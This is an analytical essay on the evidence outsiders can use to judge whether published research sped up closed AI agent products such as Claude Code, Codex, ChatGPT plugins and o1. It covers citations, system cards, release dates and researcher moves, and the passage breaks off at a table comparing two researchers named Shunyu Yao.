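# Evidence sources for tracing research ideas into closed frontier agent products

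## What would show that a published idea sped up a closed agent product?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can trigger actions such as editing a file, running a command or filling in a web form. A closed agent product is a commercial agent whose developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training methods or internal records private. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. OpenAI's Codex is another because its models are private, although OpenAI publishes part of its code.

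Commercial agents often have features that resemble designs in published papers, but the companies rarely say where a design came from. Outsiders therefore infer the influence of research from evidence such as citations, dates, job moves, interviews, documentation, leaked code and court records.

A paper sped up a product if the product gained a capability earlier than it would have without the paper. A resemblance between the two falls well short of showing this, and how far short depends partly on which parts of the product outsiders can inspect.

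### The parts of an agent product

In *Lecture 11* of his course on training language models, Lambert divides a current system into model weights, tools and harness. Tools are actions the model can take, such as searching the web. The harness, which research papers often call a scaffold, is the software that runs those actions, feeds the results back to the model and manages how much text it receives at once. A fourth ingredient, post-training, acts through the weights. It is the later stage of training, in which a developer uses examples and rewards to shape the model's behavior, including when and how it calls tools.

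Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven, nearly all built for programming work, and sorts their contents into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add extensions. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists only four requirements: a loop, a tool interface, management of the model's context, and some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. It also distinguishes a harness from an agent framework, which is a library that developers import to build their own agents.

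Outsiders can read the code of some harnesses, but they can't inspect any closed model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, 23 of them fully closed. The developers of the other seven, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, publish the harness or framework. Claude Code was still proprietary in September 2026, according to JDN's *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026), and Barbaste and colleagues could include it in their work only because a snapshot of its source was circulating.

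Much less is public about the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average was about 40 out of 100. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics. The previous year's average was 58, but the 2025 edition changed the questions and the set of companies, so the low score is more reliable than the size of the drop. Developers seldom release training code, according to Stanford's annual AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

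The company selling an agent often doesn't know how the underlying model was trained either. Most of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze agents use only OpenAI models, so HubSpot could disclose everything about its own software and still be unable to say which papers shaped the models' training.

Being able to read a harness's code also doesn't show how much the harness contributes. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the formats of some common tools as "trained-in", meaning that Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact formats. Anyone can read the formats, but the training that makes them work well stays inside the company. Lambert reports an NVIDIA experiment that gives a sense of how much difference such training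 can make. The researchers trained one model with the same method and tasks through different harnesses, and measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. Training through the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to the model, raised the score from 3.8 to 26.4. Training through Qwen Code, which the model already handled well, raised it from 34.6 to 35.2. Someone with only the Codex source code couldn't tell the model that scored 3.8 from the one that scored 26.4.

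### One request through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), traces how Codex handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness combines standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request, then sends them to OpenAI's server. The server arranges them into a prompt and adds its own system message.

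The model's first output contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to run a function. Here the request is to run a command that prints the README. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. Anthropic says of Claude that "the model never runs anything on its own", and the same is true of Codex. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the earlier prompt and sends everything back to the model. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps an edit, which the harness handles the same way. The turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message, such as "I added a diagram...", instead of a tool call. Lambert traces this alternation of reasoning and action to ReAct, a method first posted in 2022.

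With Codex, an outsider can read much of this traffic, including the tool definitions, the bundled instructions, the command and its result. The server controls the system message, and the reasoning comes back as a short summary plus an encrypted block. Visibility can also shrink between versions. When a conversation grew too long, early versions of Codex told the model to summarise it and continued from the resulting text. Bolin explains that Codex now calls a special function on OpenAI's server, which returns a shorter history that includes an encrypted item. This change makes it harder to check whether Codex compresses its history by some published method.

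### Use, source, gain and acceleration

People who say a paper "influenced" a product may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

*Use* means that the product contains the idea, wherever it came from. *Source* means that the developer took the idea from the publication, directly or through others. *Gain* is the capability the product would lose without the idea. Researchers usually measure it with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and records the change in performance. *Acceleration* is how much later the product would have had the capability without the publication.

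An invented case shows the difference between using a published idea and being sped up by it. A company called Lathe sells a coding agent. In March, a university group publishes a method in which an agent writes a test that reproduces a bug before trying to fix it. In September, Lathe releases a version that does the same. Users can watch the agent write the test, so they can tell that the product uses the method.

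Now suppose that Lathe's engineers had put the feature in a planning document in January because careful programmers already fix bugs that way, and that none of them had come across the paper or anything derived from it. Then the paper was not the source of the feature. This is independent discovery, which is plausible for an idea that any experienced programmer might have. The feature may still be very valuable, but the paper contributed none of that value, and the acceleration is zero.

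In another version of the story, an engineer at Lathe reads the paper in March and builds the feature from it. When the company switches the feature off in a trial, the agent fixes a tenth fewer bugs. The answers for use, source and gain are now all yes. But a colleague had been reading customer complaints about fixes that didn't work, and would have tried the same thing in May. Because Lathe ships major versions in September, the feature would have gone out in the same release without the paper, so the acceleration is again zero or close to it.

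If the product's developers didn't get the idea from the paper, borrowing it can't have sped up their work. If they did, the time saved could be anywhere from nothing to years, and the facts that would narrow that range (the colleague, the complaints, the release calendar) are internal to the company. Outsiders could have read the citation, timed the release and even measured the gain without learning any of those facts. This is the main reason to keep the four questions apart. The first is about something often visible in the product, while the last is about what would have happened without the published idea, which has to be estimated with a model of the alternatives.

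### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose Lathe publishes a technical report that cites the university paper. How much should that change an outsider's mind about source?

The answer depends on a comparison. If the design did come from the paper, the developer might or might not cite it. If the design did not come from the paper, the developer might cite it all the same, out of courtesy or because someone added a related-work paragraph at the end. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. It enters the calculation like this:

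odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a citation is 0.3 if the design came from the paper and 0.2 if it did not. Seeing the citation then multiplies the odds that the design came from the paper by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. An outsider who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Someone who began at 10% ends at about 14%. The citation is therefore real but weak evidence that the design came from the paper.

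With the same numbers, a missing citation is even weaker evidence. Its probability is 0.7 under one explanation and 0.8 under the other, so a 50% belief in the former falls only to about 47%. Treating a company's silence as a denial would therefore be a mistake.

Suppose the product's code contains a misspelled function name that also appears in the code released with the paper. If such a match occurs in one case in ten when the design came from the paper and one in a thousand when it did not (these numbers are also invented), the likelihood ratio is 100. Finding the match would then raise the probability that the design came from the paper from 50% to 99%. Such matches will usually be absent even where there was borrowing, but one that does turn up is stronger evidence than many citations because it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

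Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each explanation. Two independent items, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a 50% probability to 69%, but a citation in a technical report and the same citation in a blog post based on the report count as one item.

The other caution, which matters more here, is that a likelihood ratio applies only to the question it was calculated for. If Lathe did take the design from the paper, its staff would be about equally likely to cite the paper whether the design saved them six months or a week. The ratio for those two hypotheses is then close to 1, so the citation does little to distinguish them. Someone could have excellent evidence, and be nearly certain, that the design came from the paper, yet know no more than before about how much time it saved.

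### How an idea gets from a paper into a product

The evidence to expect depends on how the idea reached the product. The table lists the main routes and the traces each would tend to leave.

| Route | Likely traces | Weakness of the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the paper | Citation; the paper's own terms in prompts, code or documentation | People borrow without citing and cite without borrowing |
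| The company hires an author | Public job change; the author's name on a launch post | Places the knowledge in the company without showing that anyone used it |
| Open-source framework | Imported library, licence notice, copied code | Vanish if engineers rewrite the design themselves |
| Benchmark | Published scores; features that suit the test | Teams facing the same test may reach the same solution separately |
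| Talk or conversation | Slides, a recording, a later recollection | Often there are none |
| Rival product | Matching names and file formats; tools for importing a rival's data | Lead to the rival and stop there |

Influence through a framework should be the easiest kind to check, because an imported library is visible in source code. Barbaste and colleagues looked for such imports and found that none of the harnesses they studied runs on a general agent framework such as LangChain, and that Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own frameworks. This is weak evidence against influence, because an engineer can study how a framework arranges its loop and then write a new one in an afternoon. If most teams prefer to write their own, we would expect the import to be missing whether or not a framework influenced them.

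Borrowing from a rival product is much easier to trace than borrowing from a paper. Barbaste and colleagues compared copies of eight harnesses saved in April 2026 with the July versions. By July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (points at which a user's own scripts can run) word for word and added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. Identical vocabulary is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the match is strong evidence that OpenAI drew on Anthropic's product, but it doesn't show where Anthropic got the underlying idea.

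Because companies copy each other on this scale, an idea's presence in many products also doesn't show that it came from a well-known paper. JDN puts the overlap between the options of Codex and Claude Code at 95%. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A company may adopt such a standard because its customers ask for it, so all 20 products may support it because one company adopted it first and the others followed to keep up.

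An idea can influence a product without appearing in its code. According to Lambert, the Kimi team trained its Kimi K3 model inside several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, so that it would not become too dependent on one. Through this training, the model's weights could pick up a habit that those harnesses encourage, even if no one on the team had read the paper that first described it.

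An idea can also take several routes in sequence, such as from a paper into a framework, then into one company's agent, and then into a competitor's. The competitor's engineers could then truthfully say they had never heard of the paper, even though it was the source of the idea.

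## What do technical reports, system cards and launch posts credit?

The developer's own account is the most direct evidence of where an idea came from. It can appear in a launch post, which announces a product, or in a system card, which accompanies a model or product and mostly covers testing, risks and safeguards. It can also appear in a technical report, which explains how the developer built a model and how the model scores, usually without peer review. A company can leave its sources out of any of these documents, whereas a US patent applicant must disclose earlier work that it knows to be relevant.

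### The credits in the ChatGPT plugins post

In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside tools, which it called plugins. The launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), describes a web browser, a code interpreter that runs Python, a retrieval tool that searches a user's own documents, and a way for other companies to connect their services. OpenAI writes that browsing was "motivated by past work" and names WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot2 and LaMDA2 "and others". WebGPT was an experimental system that OpenAI built in 2021, as TechCrunch noted in its launch coverage. The other three came from DeepMind, Meta and Google, respectively.

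| Feature | Research that OpenAI names | Software and companies that OpenAI names |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot2, LaMDA2 "and others" | Microsoft's Bing search |
| Code interpreter | None | Python |
| Document retrieval | None | OpenAI's own embeddings; six vector databases |
| Third-party plugins | None | The OpenAPI format; twelve launch partners, including Expedia and Slack |

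The browsing credit is fairly good evidence of where the idea came from. Readers of a launch post don't expect a literature survey, so OpenAI had little reason to mention the four systems unless someone there thought they mattered. An outsider can conclude that the staff knew the earlier work and counted it among their reasons for building a browser. But the credit is for a very general idea, that a language model becomes more useful if it can read the internet. OpenAI doesn't say which parts of the browser's design came from which system, or whether anything from GopherCite's training method ended up in ChatGPT.

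The post's list of contributors strengthens the connection. It includes Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman, who co-wrote the WebGPT paper, and Jacob Menick, the first-listed author of the GopherCite paper, who had worked at DeepMind. At least one of the outside systems credited in the post therefore had an author at OpenAI by the time of the launch, though OpenAI doesn't say which contributors worked on which plugin.

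WebGPT looks like the closest predecessor of the ChatGPT browsing plugin. It answered questions by searching Bing through a text-based browser and quoting the pages it found. The plugin also used Bing and a text-based browser, and cited its sources. The WebGPT research may have saved OpenAI a good deal of time, but publishing the paper didn't, because OpenAI already knew what was in it.

The three outside systems are different, since OpenAI would have learned about them mostly from what their developers published (or, in Menick's case, by hiring an author). But OpenAI already had a working web-browsing model in 2021, so it probably had less to gain from them than a company starting from nothing. How much less depends on what its engineers took from each system, which the credit doesn't show.

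OpenAI's research credit also covers only the browser, which was in one respect the most limited of the features because it could fetch pages but couldn't submit forms. OpenAI names no research for running code or calling other companies' services, which are closer to what agents do now. It doesn't mention Toolformer, a paper on training language models to call tools that had appeared six weeks earlier. It does say that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out and that many developers were "experimenting with similar ideas". If that is right, OpenAI could have arrived at plugins in several ways, and removing any one paper would probably have delayed them very little.

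OpenAI is much more specific about Microsoft. It says the browser inherits "substantial work from Microsoft" on source reliability and filtering out harmful content because it retrieves pages through Bing's search service. The product calls this service whenever it searches, so there is little doubt that it is used. But the credit is to a supplier, so it doesn't help trace a publication.

### How system cards divide their space

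System cards are far longer than launch posts, so they have more room for credits. The table below shows how many pages each subject gets in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The counts are based on the card's table of contents and run from each part's first page to the page before the next part begins.

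| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction, including the account of training | 3 |
| Risk evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 |
| Agentic safety | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) | 49 |
| Model welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The account of training takes up less than one of these 195 pages. In it, Anthropic says that it deduplicated its data, filtered it with classification, used some synthetic data generated by other models, and then trained the model further towards the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote itself. Researchers have published a great deal on deduplication, filtering and synthetic data, but Anthropic cites none of it here. Readers can therefore learn from this passage that Anthropic used a few broad techniques, but not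 where it got its versions of them.

The capabilities part of the card has 34 headings for separate evaluations, including SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and several in biology and chemistry. No heading in the card's table of contents names an outside method for building an agent. The closest is "Multi-Agent Harnesses", but it is listed among the evaluations, so it may describe a set-up that Anthropic built for testing.

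OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance. The section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, and "Alignment Values Training" takes up about a page. By contrast, the sections on alignment and on monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what the model is doing) run from page 20 to page 70. The headings also name two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

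Later cards seem to follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a "Model Data and Training" section followed by long lists of evaluations and safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for the next version of Mythos in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and titled his part on training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

System cards clearly credit benchmarks more readily than methods in their headings, as we would expect. A developer can't report a score without naming the test, but it can describe its training without naming anyone. Developers even name tests made by their rivals. Anthropic's card, for example, has a section on HealthBench, which OpenAI created.

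Headings are a coarse measure, because a developer can credit a method in one sentence under a heading about something else. A finer test would sort every reference into benchmarks, safety tests, the developer's own work and outside methods that the product uses. It would have to include links in the running text, which Anthropic uses heavily, as well as any bibliography.

The last of those categories would be the hardest to fill correctly. A system card may cite a method because the developer used it in an evaluation. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, notes that OpenAI warned in its o1 system card that further scaffolding might bring out more capability than the evaluations had found. Scaffolding here means something a tester adds to the model. If a developer cited a paper on scaffolds in such a passage, someone counting references could easily mistake the citation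 for a credit for the product's design.

### Why a developer might name a paper

Even when a document cites a method, the developer may not have used it. Some references are a courtesy to colleagues or a well-known group, and others give background. For example, OpenAI's plugins post cites the company's own working paper on the economic effects of language models with tools, along with other researchers' findings on jobs, but those findings are unlikely to have shaped the code.

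Other references are there for comparison. In its September card, Anthropic says it generally took the scores of other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, which requires naming plenty of competitors' work. Such a reference shows that Anthropic knew about a rival's results, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed the rival's design.

Who gets cited also depends on habits that have little to do with influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers tended to cite other industry-funded papers and more recent work. The excess the study reports for industry-funded work is only 2%, which is smaller than its term "insular" might suggest, and it did not cover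 system cards.

The preference for recent work may be the bigger problem for tracing an idea. Suppose a university group publishes a method in 2021 and a company's researchers publish a refinement of it in 2024. A developer that cites only the refinement accurately reports what its staff read, but an outsider who relies on that citation will credit the idea to the wrong group and date it three years too late.

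Companies often credit themselves in launch posts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that "for many developers, the agentic AI era began with Sonnet-class models", and names three earlier Anthropic releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say in that passage whose research it was. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mostly lists things the models did in testing, such as formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These posts are at least partly advertisements, and describing what a company learned from others wouldn't help sell the model.

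### Why a developer might name nothing

System cards have a different purpose, which gives developers little reason to discuss where their ideas came from. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that such documents take part in "the public justification of deployment", in which a company tries to persuade readers that it has tested the model and reduced its risks enough to release it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon doesn't need to know which paper inspired its tool calling. If Samadi is right, we would expect few credits to outside methods even from a company with nothing to hide.

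Companies do keep some technical information secret. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the models that Anthropic released in June 2026, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) observes that companies commonly justify limits on outside access by appealing to trade secrets, privacy and security. A citation can reveal a trade secret by showing competitors which of the hundreds of papers published that month was worth building on, even if the company describes nothing else about its method.

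The large labs may also be publishing less of the research in which such credits would normally appear. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) say in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. They counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing each paper with authors from several institutions among those institutions, and found 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. That is about a dozen a year each, which leaves few places to acknowledge what went into several generations of products. The totals exclude system cards and product promotions, the kinds of documents discussed here.

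Because of secrecy and the document's purpose, developers are likely to omit credits whether or not they borrowed anything, so a missing credit is as weak a piece of evidence as the missing citation in the Lathe example. A credit that does appear can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer names a particular paper as a source in a system card one time in fifty when the design came from that paper, and one time in five hundred when it did not. Finding a credit would then raise a 50% belief that the design came from the paper to about 91%, while finding none would lower it only to about 49.5%. Under these assumptions, searching system cards for credits is worthwhile even though most searches will find none.

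Which documents were searched also matters. Samadi found that Google DeepMind had spread its account of Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a separate safety report and a methods supplement. Someone who read only the model card could easily report that the company had left out information that appears in the other two documents. Companies also tend to explain designs in engineering posts and developer guides, because programmers need to know how something works.

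### How much of what companies disclose can outsiders check?

The reliability of a credit depends on the statement it appears in, and several recent audits have tested how far outsiders can rely on companies' public statements. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and scored each on six criteria to assess whether a reader could validate it using only the information released with it. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how a test was run, and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat it.

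*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) used a larger sample and got a higher figure. It examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. On its three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

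The two results are compatible because a claim can have decent support even when readers don't have enough information to check it, and because the samples differ. Chaudhury's sample is small but closer to the subject here, since he was interested in frontier labs' disclosures.

The indexes by Wan and colleagues and by Staufer and colleagues, described earlier, show how much companies leave out. An outsider therefore has a partial record and can verify only some of it.

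Chaudhury and Mahule looked at claims about model performance and safety, for which a developer could in principle release the test, the settings and the raw results. They did not audit credits to earlier work. OpenAI's statement that earlier work motivated its browser is harder to check, because it concerns what its staff had read and were thinking when they decided to build it. Emails or planning documents from 2022 might settle the matter.

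## What can publication and release dates prove?

Outsiders can compare dates without relying on a company's candor. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, record the day each paper was submitted, and news outlets report product launches. If a product came out before a paper, its design can't have come from that paper, but a product that came out afterwards may still have been designed without any influence from it.

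### Which date counts

A published idea and a product feature each have several dates, and outsiders rarely know all of them.

| Date | What happens | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Someone thinks of the design | A later recollection, or an internal plan that surfaces, such as Anthropic's 2021 roadmap |
| First working prototype | The design runs for the first time | Little at the time; ReAct had a prototype in 2021, a year before its preprint |
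| Preprint | Anyone can read the paper | An exact date, sometimes for several versions |
| Conference paper | The paper appears after peer review | An exact date, often months after the preprint |
| Internal use | The developer's staff start using the feature | An occasional remark in an interview |
| Limited release | Some customers get the feature | A launch post |
| General release | All the intended customers get it | A launch post or press report |

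Dating a paper by its conference instead of its preprint can reverse a conclusion about influence. The Toolformer preprint appeared on 9 February 2023, OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March, and Toolformer appeared at NeurIPS that December. Someone who used the conference date would conclude that Toolformer came too late to influence plugins, but anyone at OpenAI could have read the preprint in February.

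Release dates can be ambiguous too. OpenAI began giving a small group of users access to the browsing plugin in March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI released browsing in June, quickly withdrew it, and brought it back for paying customers around the end of September. The gap between Toolformer and "ChatGPT browsing" is six weeks, about four months, or more than seven months, depending on which release counts.

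A paper can have supplied a product's design only if it became public before the developer settled on that design. Outsiders usually know when the paper became public and when the product came out, but all they know about the design decision is that it came before the release. If the product came out before the paper, the design was also settled before the paper, so the published paper can't be the source. If the paper came out first, the design could have been settled before or after it, and the two known dates can't show which.

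If a product was released before a paper's preprint appeared, the dates rule out only the published text as a source for that release. The developer may have learned of the idea earlier, because authors circulate drafts, give talks and change jobs. Later versions of the product could also draw on the paper.

### Toolformer and ChatGPT plugins

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a language model to decide for itself when to call a tool. They gave the model a few handwritten examples of calls to a tool such as a calculator, then had it insert possible calls into a large collection of web text. They ran each call and kept it only if

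L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the following words when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The researchers kept a call if its result made the text easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls in place. They did this for five tools.

The part of ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI described worked differently. Each plugin's developer wrote a description of what the plugin did and how to call it, and ChatGPT received the descriptions of the enabled plugins in its prompt. A company could therefore add a tool without retraining the model. OpenAI doesn't explain in its launch post how it trained the model to follow these descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether it used anything like the Toolformer filter.

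The two do share a general idea, that a model decides when to call outside software. The Decoder noted the resemblance in its launch coverage, calling the behavior "similar to Meta's Toolformer" (most of the paper's authors worked at Meta), but it named OpenAI's own WebGPT as the origin of the browsing plugin. The general idea was also older than Toolformer. Schick and colleagues cite several earlier systems that used tools, including Google's LaMDA, and present their advance as enabling tool use without large amounts of human labelling or a restriction to particular tasks.

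A company in a hurry might have read the preprint and built plugins in 42 days, but it seems much more likely that OpenAI's project was under way before the preprint appeared on 9 February. By the launch, twelve outside companies had created plugins, and testers inside and outside OpenAI had looked for ways to abuse the system. OpenAI had also run user studies of the code interpreter, built an isolated environment for it and written documentation for developers. The launch post lists 56 contributors. It doesn't give a starting date for the project.

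A finished draft of Toolformer probably didn't reach OpenAI much earlier, either. One of the paper's examples shows its calendar tool returning "Today is Monday, January 30, 2023", which suggests that the authors were still working on the text ten days before they posted it. They could have described the project to people elsewhere before then, but neither document shows any sign that they did.

Toolformer is therefore unlikely to be why OpenAI started building plugins. It could still have influenced a late decision, such as how to format a tool call, because an engineer can change a format in an afternoon.

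### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

In the next case the closed product came first. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and kept most of its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time, and *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained.

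That same month Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had built o1 and could compare that with DeepSeek's report, so his statement is strong evidence that the methods overlapped. He was in a much worse position to know how DeepSeek had arrived at its version, and he didn't publicly identify the ideas in enough detail for others to check his claim.

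DeepSeek's report gives some support to the word "independently". DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. For each question, the training method sampled a group of answers and favored those that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek had published this method in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1. R1-Zero was not trained on any worked examples of reasoning, but its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% of the September version of o1.

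The report also describes two failures. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried tree search, which explores many partial answers, but there were too many possible continuations. A team that had obtained OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason for this trial and error.

Du and colleagues on the Kimi team also used neither tree search nor rewards for individual steps. Their preprint and DeepSeek's appeared within days of each other, too close together for either team to have trained its model after reading the other's report. But as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains, the Kimi team trained its model on long worked examples before reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that it could skip that step.

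But two teams can work independently of each other and still learn from the same third party. DeepSeek credits o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening its chain of reasoning, and Du and colleagues cite OpenAI when they introduce the idea of training such chains with reinforcement learning. Longport reports that Moonshot released two earlier reasoning models, k0-math and k1, in November and December 2024. Both came after o1, when many groups were openly trying to reproduce it.

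When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and it published charts in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It also published a few full examples of the model's reasoning, but left out the algorithm, the rewards and the training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot could therefore learn from the announcement that long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning could work, but they still had to find a version that worked. The claim of independent discovery is most plausible for that step.

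Knowing that something works can save a lot of time. Suppose a lab has four candidate methods, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right one in five months on average. If a rival's announcement rules out two of the wrong ones, the average falls to three months. The announcement also gives the lab a reason to continue after a failure. A lab that gives up if the first two of four candidates fail will miss the right method half the time.

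Synthesis AI calls R1 "an o1 replication", while Chen called its core ideas independent. Both descriptions could be right if DeepSeek set out to reproduce a result it knew was possible and worked out much of the method itself.

Dates also can't show whether one model was trained on another's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. That could be true even if Chen was right about the ideas, since a team can devise its own training method and still use someone else's data. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it prompted "models" for some of the thousands of worked examples used to start R1's training, but it doesn't name the models there. R1-Zero didn't use those examples, but its base model could have picked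 up OpenAI's outputs from the web.

The dates limit how much time OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek by publishing its whole method with the September announcement. DeepSeek released R1 without that publication 130 days later, so the saving could have been at most 130 days. It would have been smaller in practice, because DeepSeek would still have needed time to train the model.

### Short gaps and long gaps

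No such limit applies when a product follows a published paper. If OpenAI did use Toolformer, the 42-day gap shows how quickly the company acted, but not how long it would have taken without the paper.

A short gap between a paper's publication and the release of a large feature may be evidence against borrowing, though people often treat it as evidence for borrowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company building a feature from a paper has a 5% chance of releasing it within six weeks of publication, because building and testing usually take longer, and that a company already working on the same problem has a 10% chance. A release within six weeks then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 50% belief in borrowing to 33%. Six weeks is plenty of time for a small change, such as a new line in a prompt, so the ratio for such a change could easily exceed 1.

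Several groups may also produce similar work at about the same time because something else, such as a better base model, has made it possible. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) discusses other Chinese models released in the weeks around R1 and lists reinforcement learning and clever engineering among their common features.

A long gap between publication and release doesn't rule out influence. DeepSeek says that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, inspired its attempt at tree search, and it cites papers on them from 2017. The attempt came about seven years after those papers, though DeepSeek abandoned the method and an outsider examining R1 would find no trace of it. OpenAI took about fifteen months to get from WebGPT to a browsing plugin, even though the invention was its own. A company may leave a good idea alone until its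 models improve, they become cheaper to run, or customers ask for the feature.

### Matches picked after the fact

People tracing influence usually start with a successful product and then look for an earlier paper that resembles it. With enough papers to choose from, they will nearly always find one. Suppose researchers post 40 papers on agents in the two months before a launch, and each has a 5% chance of resembling the product by coincidence. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average, two papers would match, so someone could choose the more famous one.

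Looking for matches in the other direction has the same problem. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models up to that point in 2025. She may well be right, since DeepSeek published its method and many people used it. But if Moonshot had released the same Kimi k1.5 in April instead of January, it would have looked like another model inspired by R1. Anyone who dates the Kimi k1.5 report by its latest revision, from June 2025, could still mistake it for one.

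A fairer test would choose the papers before looking at the products, follow all of them for a fixed period and count those that nobody seems to have used. It would also compare each product with papers posted in the first week or two after its launch. Those papers can't have influenced the launch through publication, and most were probably almost finished by then, leaving little time to copy the product. If they resemble the product about as often as papers posted shortly before the launch do, the earlier matches are probably coincidences too.

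## What do moves between universities and labs show?

A job move can suggest how an idea might have reached a company, which dates alone can't. When Jacob Menick went from DeepMind to OpenAI, his new colleagues could ask him about details that the GopherCite paper left out. Researchers often announce such moves, and their papers list their affiliations, so outsiders can follow many careers without help from the companies. They first need to confirm that they are following the right person, then work out what that person brought and whether the company had hired them for something it was already building.

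### Two researchers called Shunyu Yao

Two prominent AI researchers are named Shunyu Yao. One is first author on the ReAct paper, which introduced the method of alternating reasoning and action. The other is a physicist who moved into AI in 2024. Their names differ by one character in Chinese. Tech Buzz China (2026) profiles the physicist, and its *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026) covers the ReAct researcher.

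| | Author of ReAct | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
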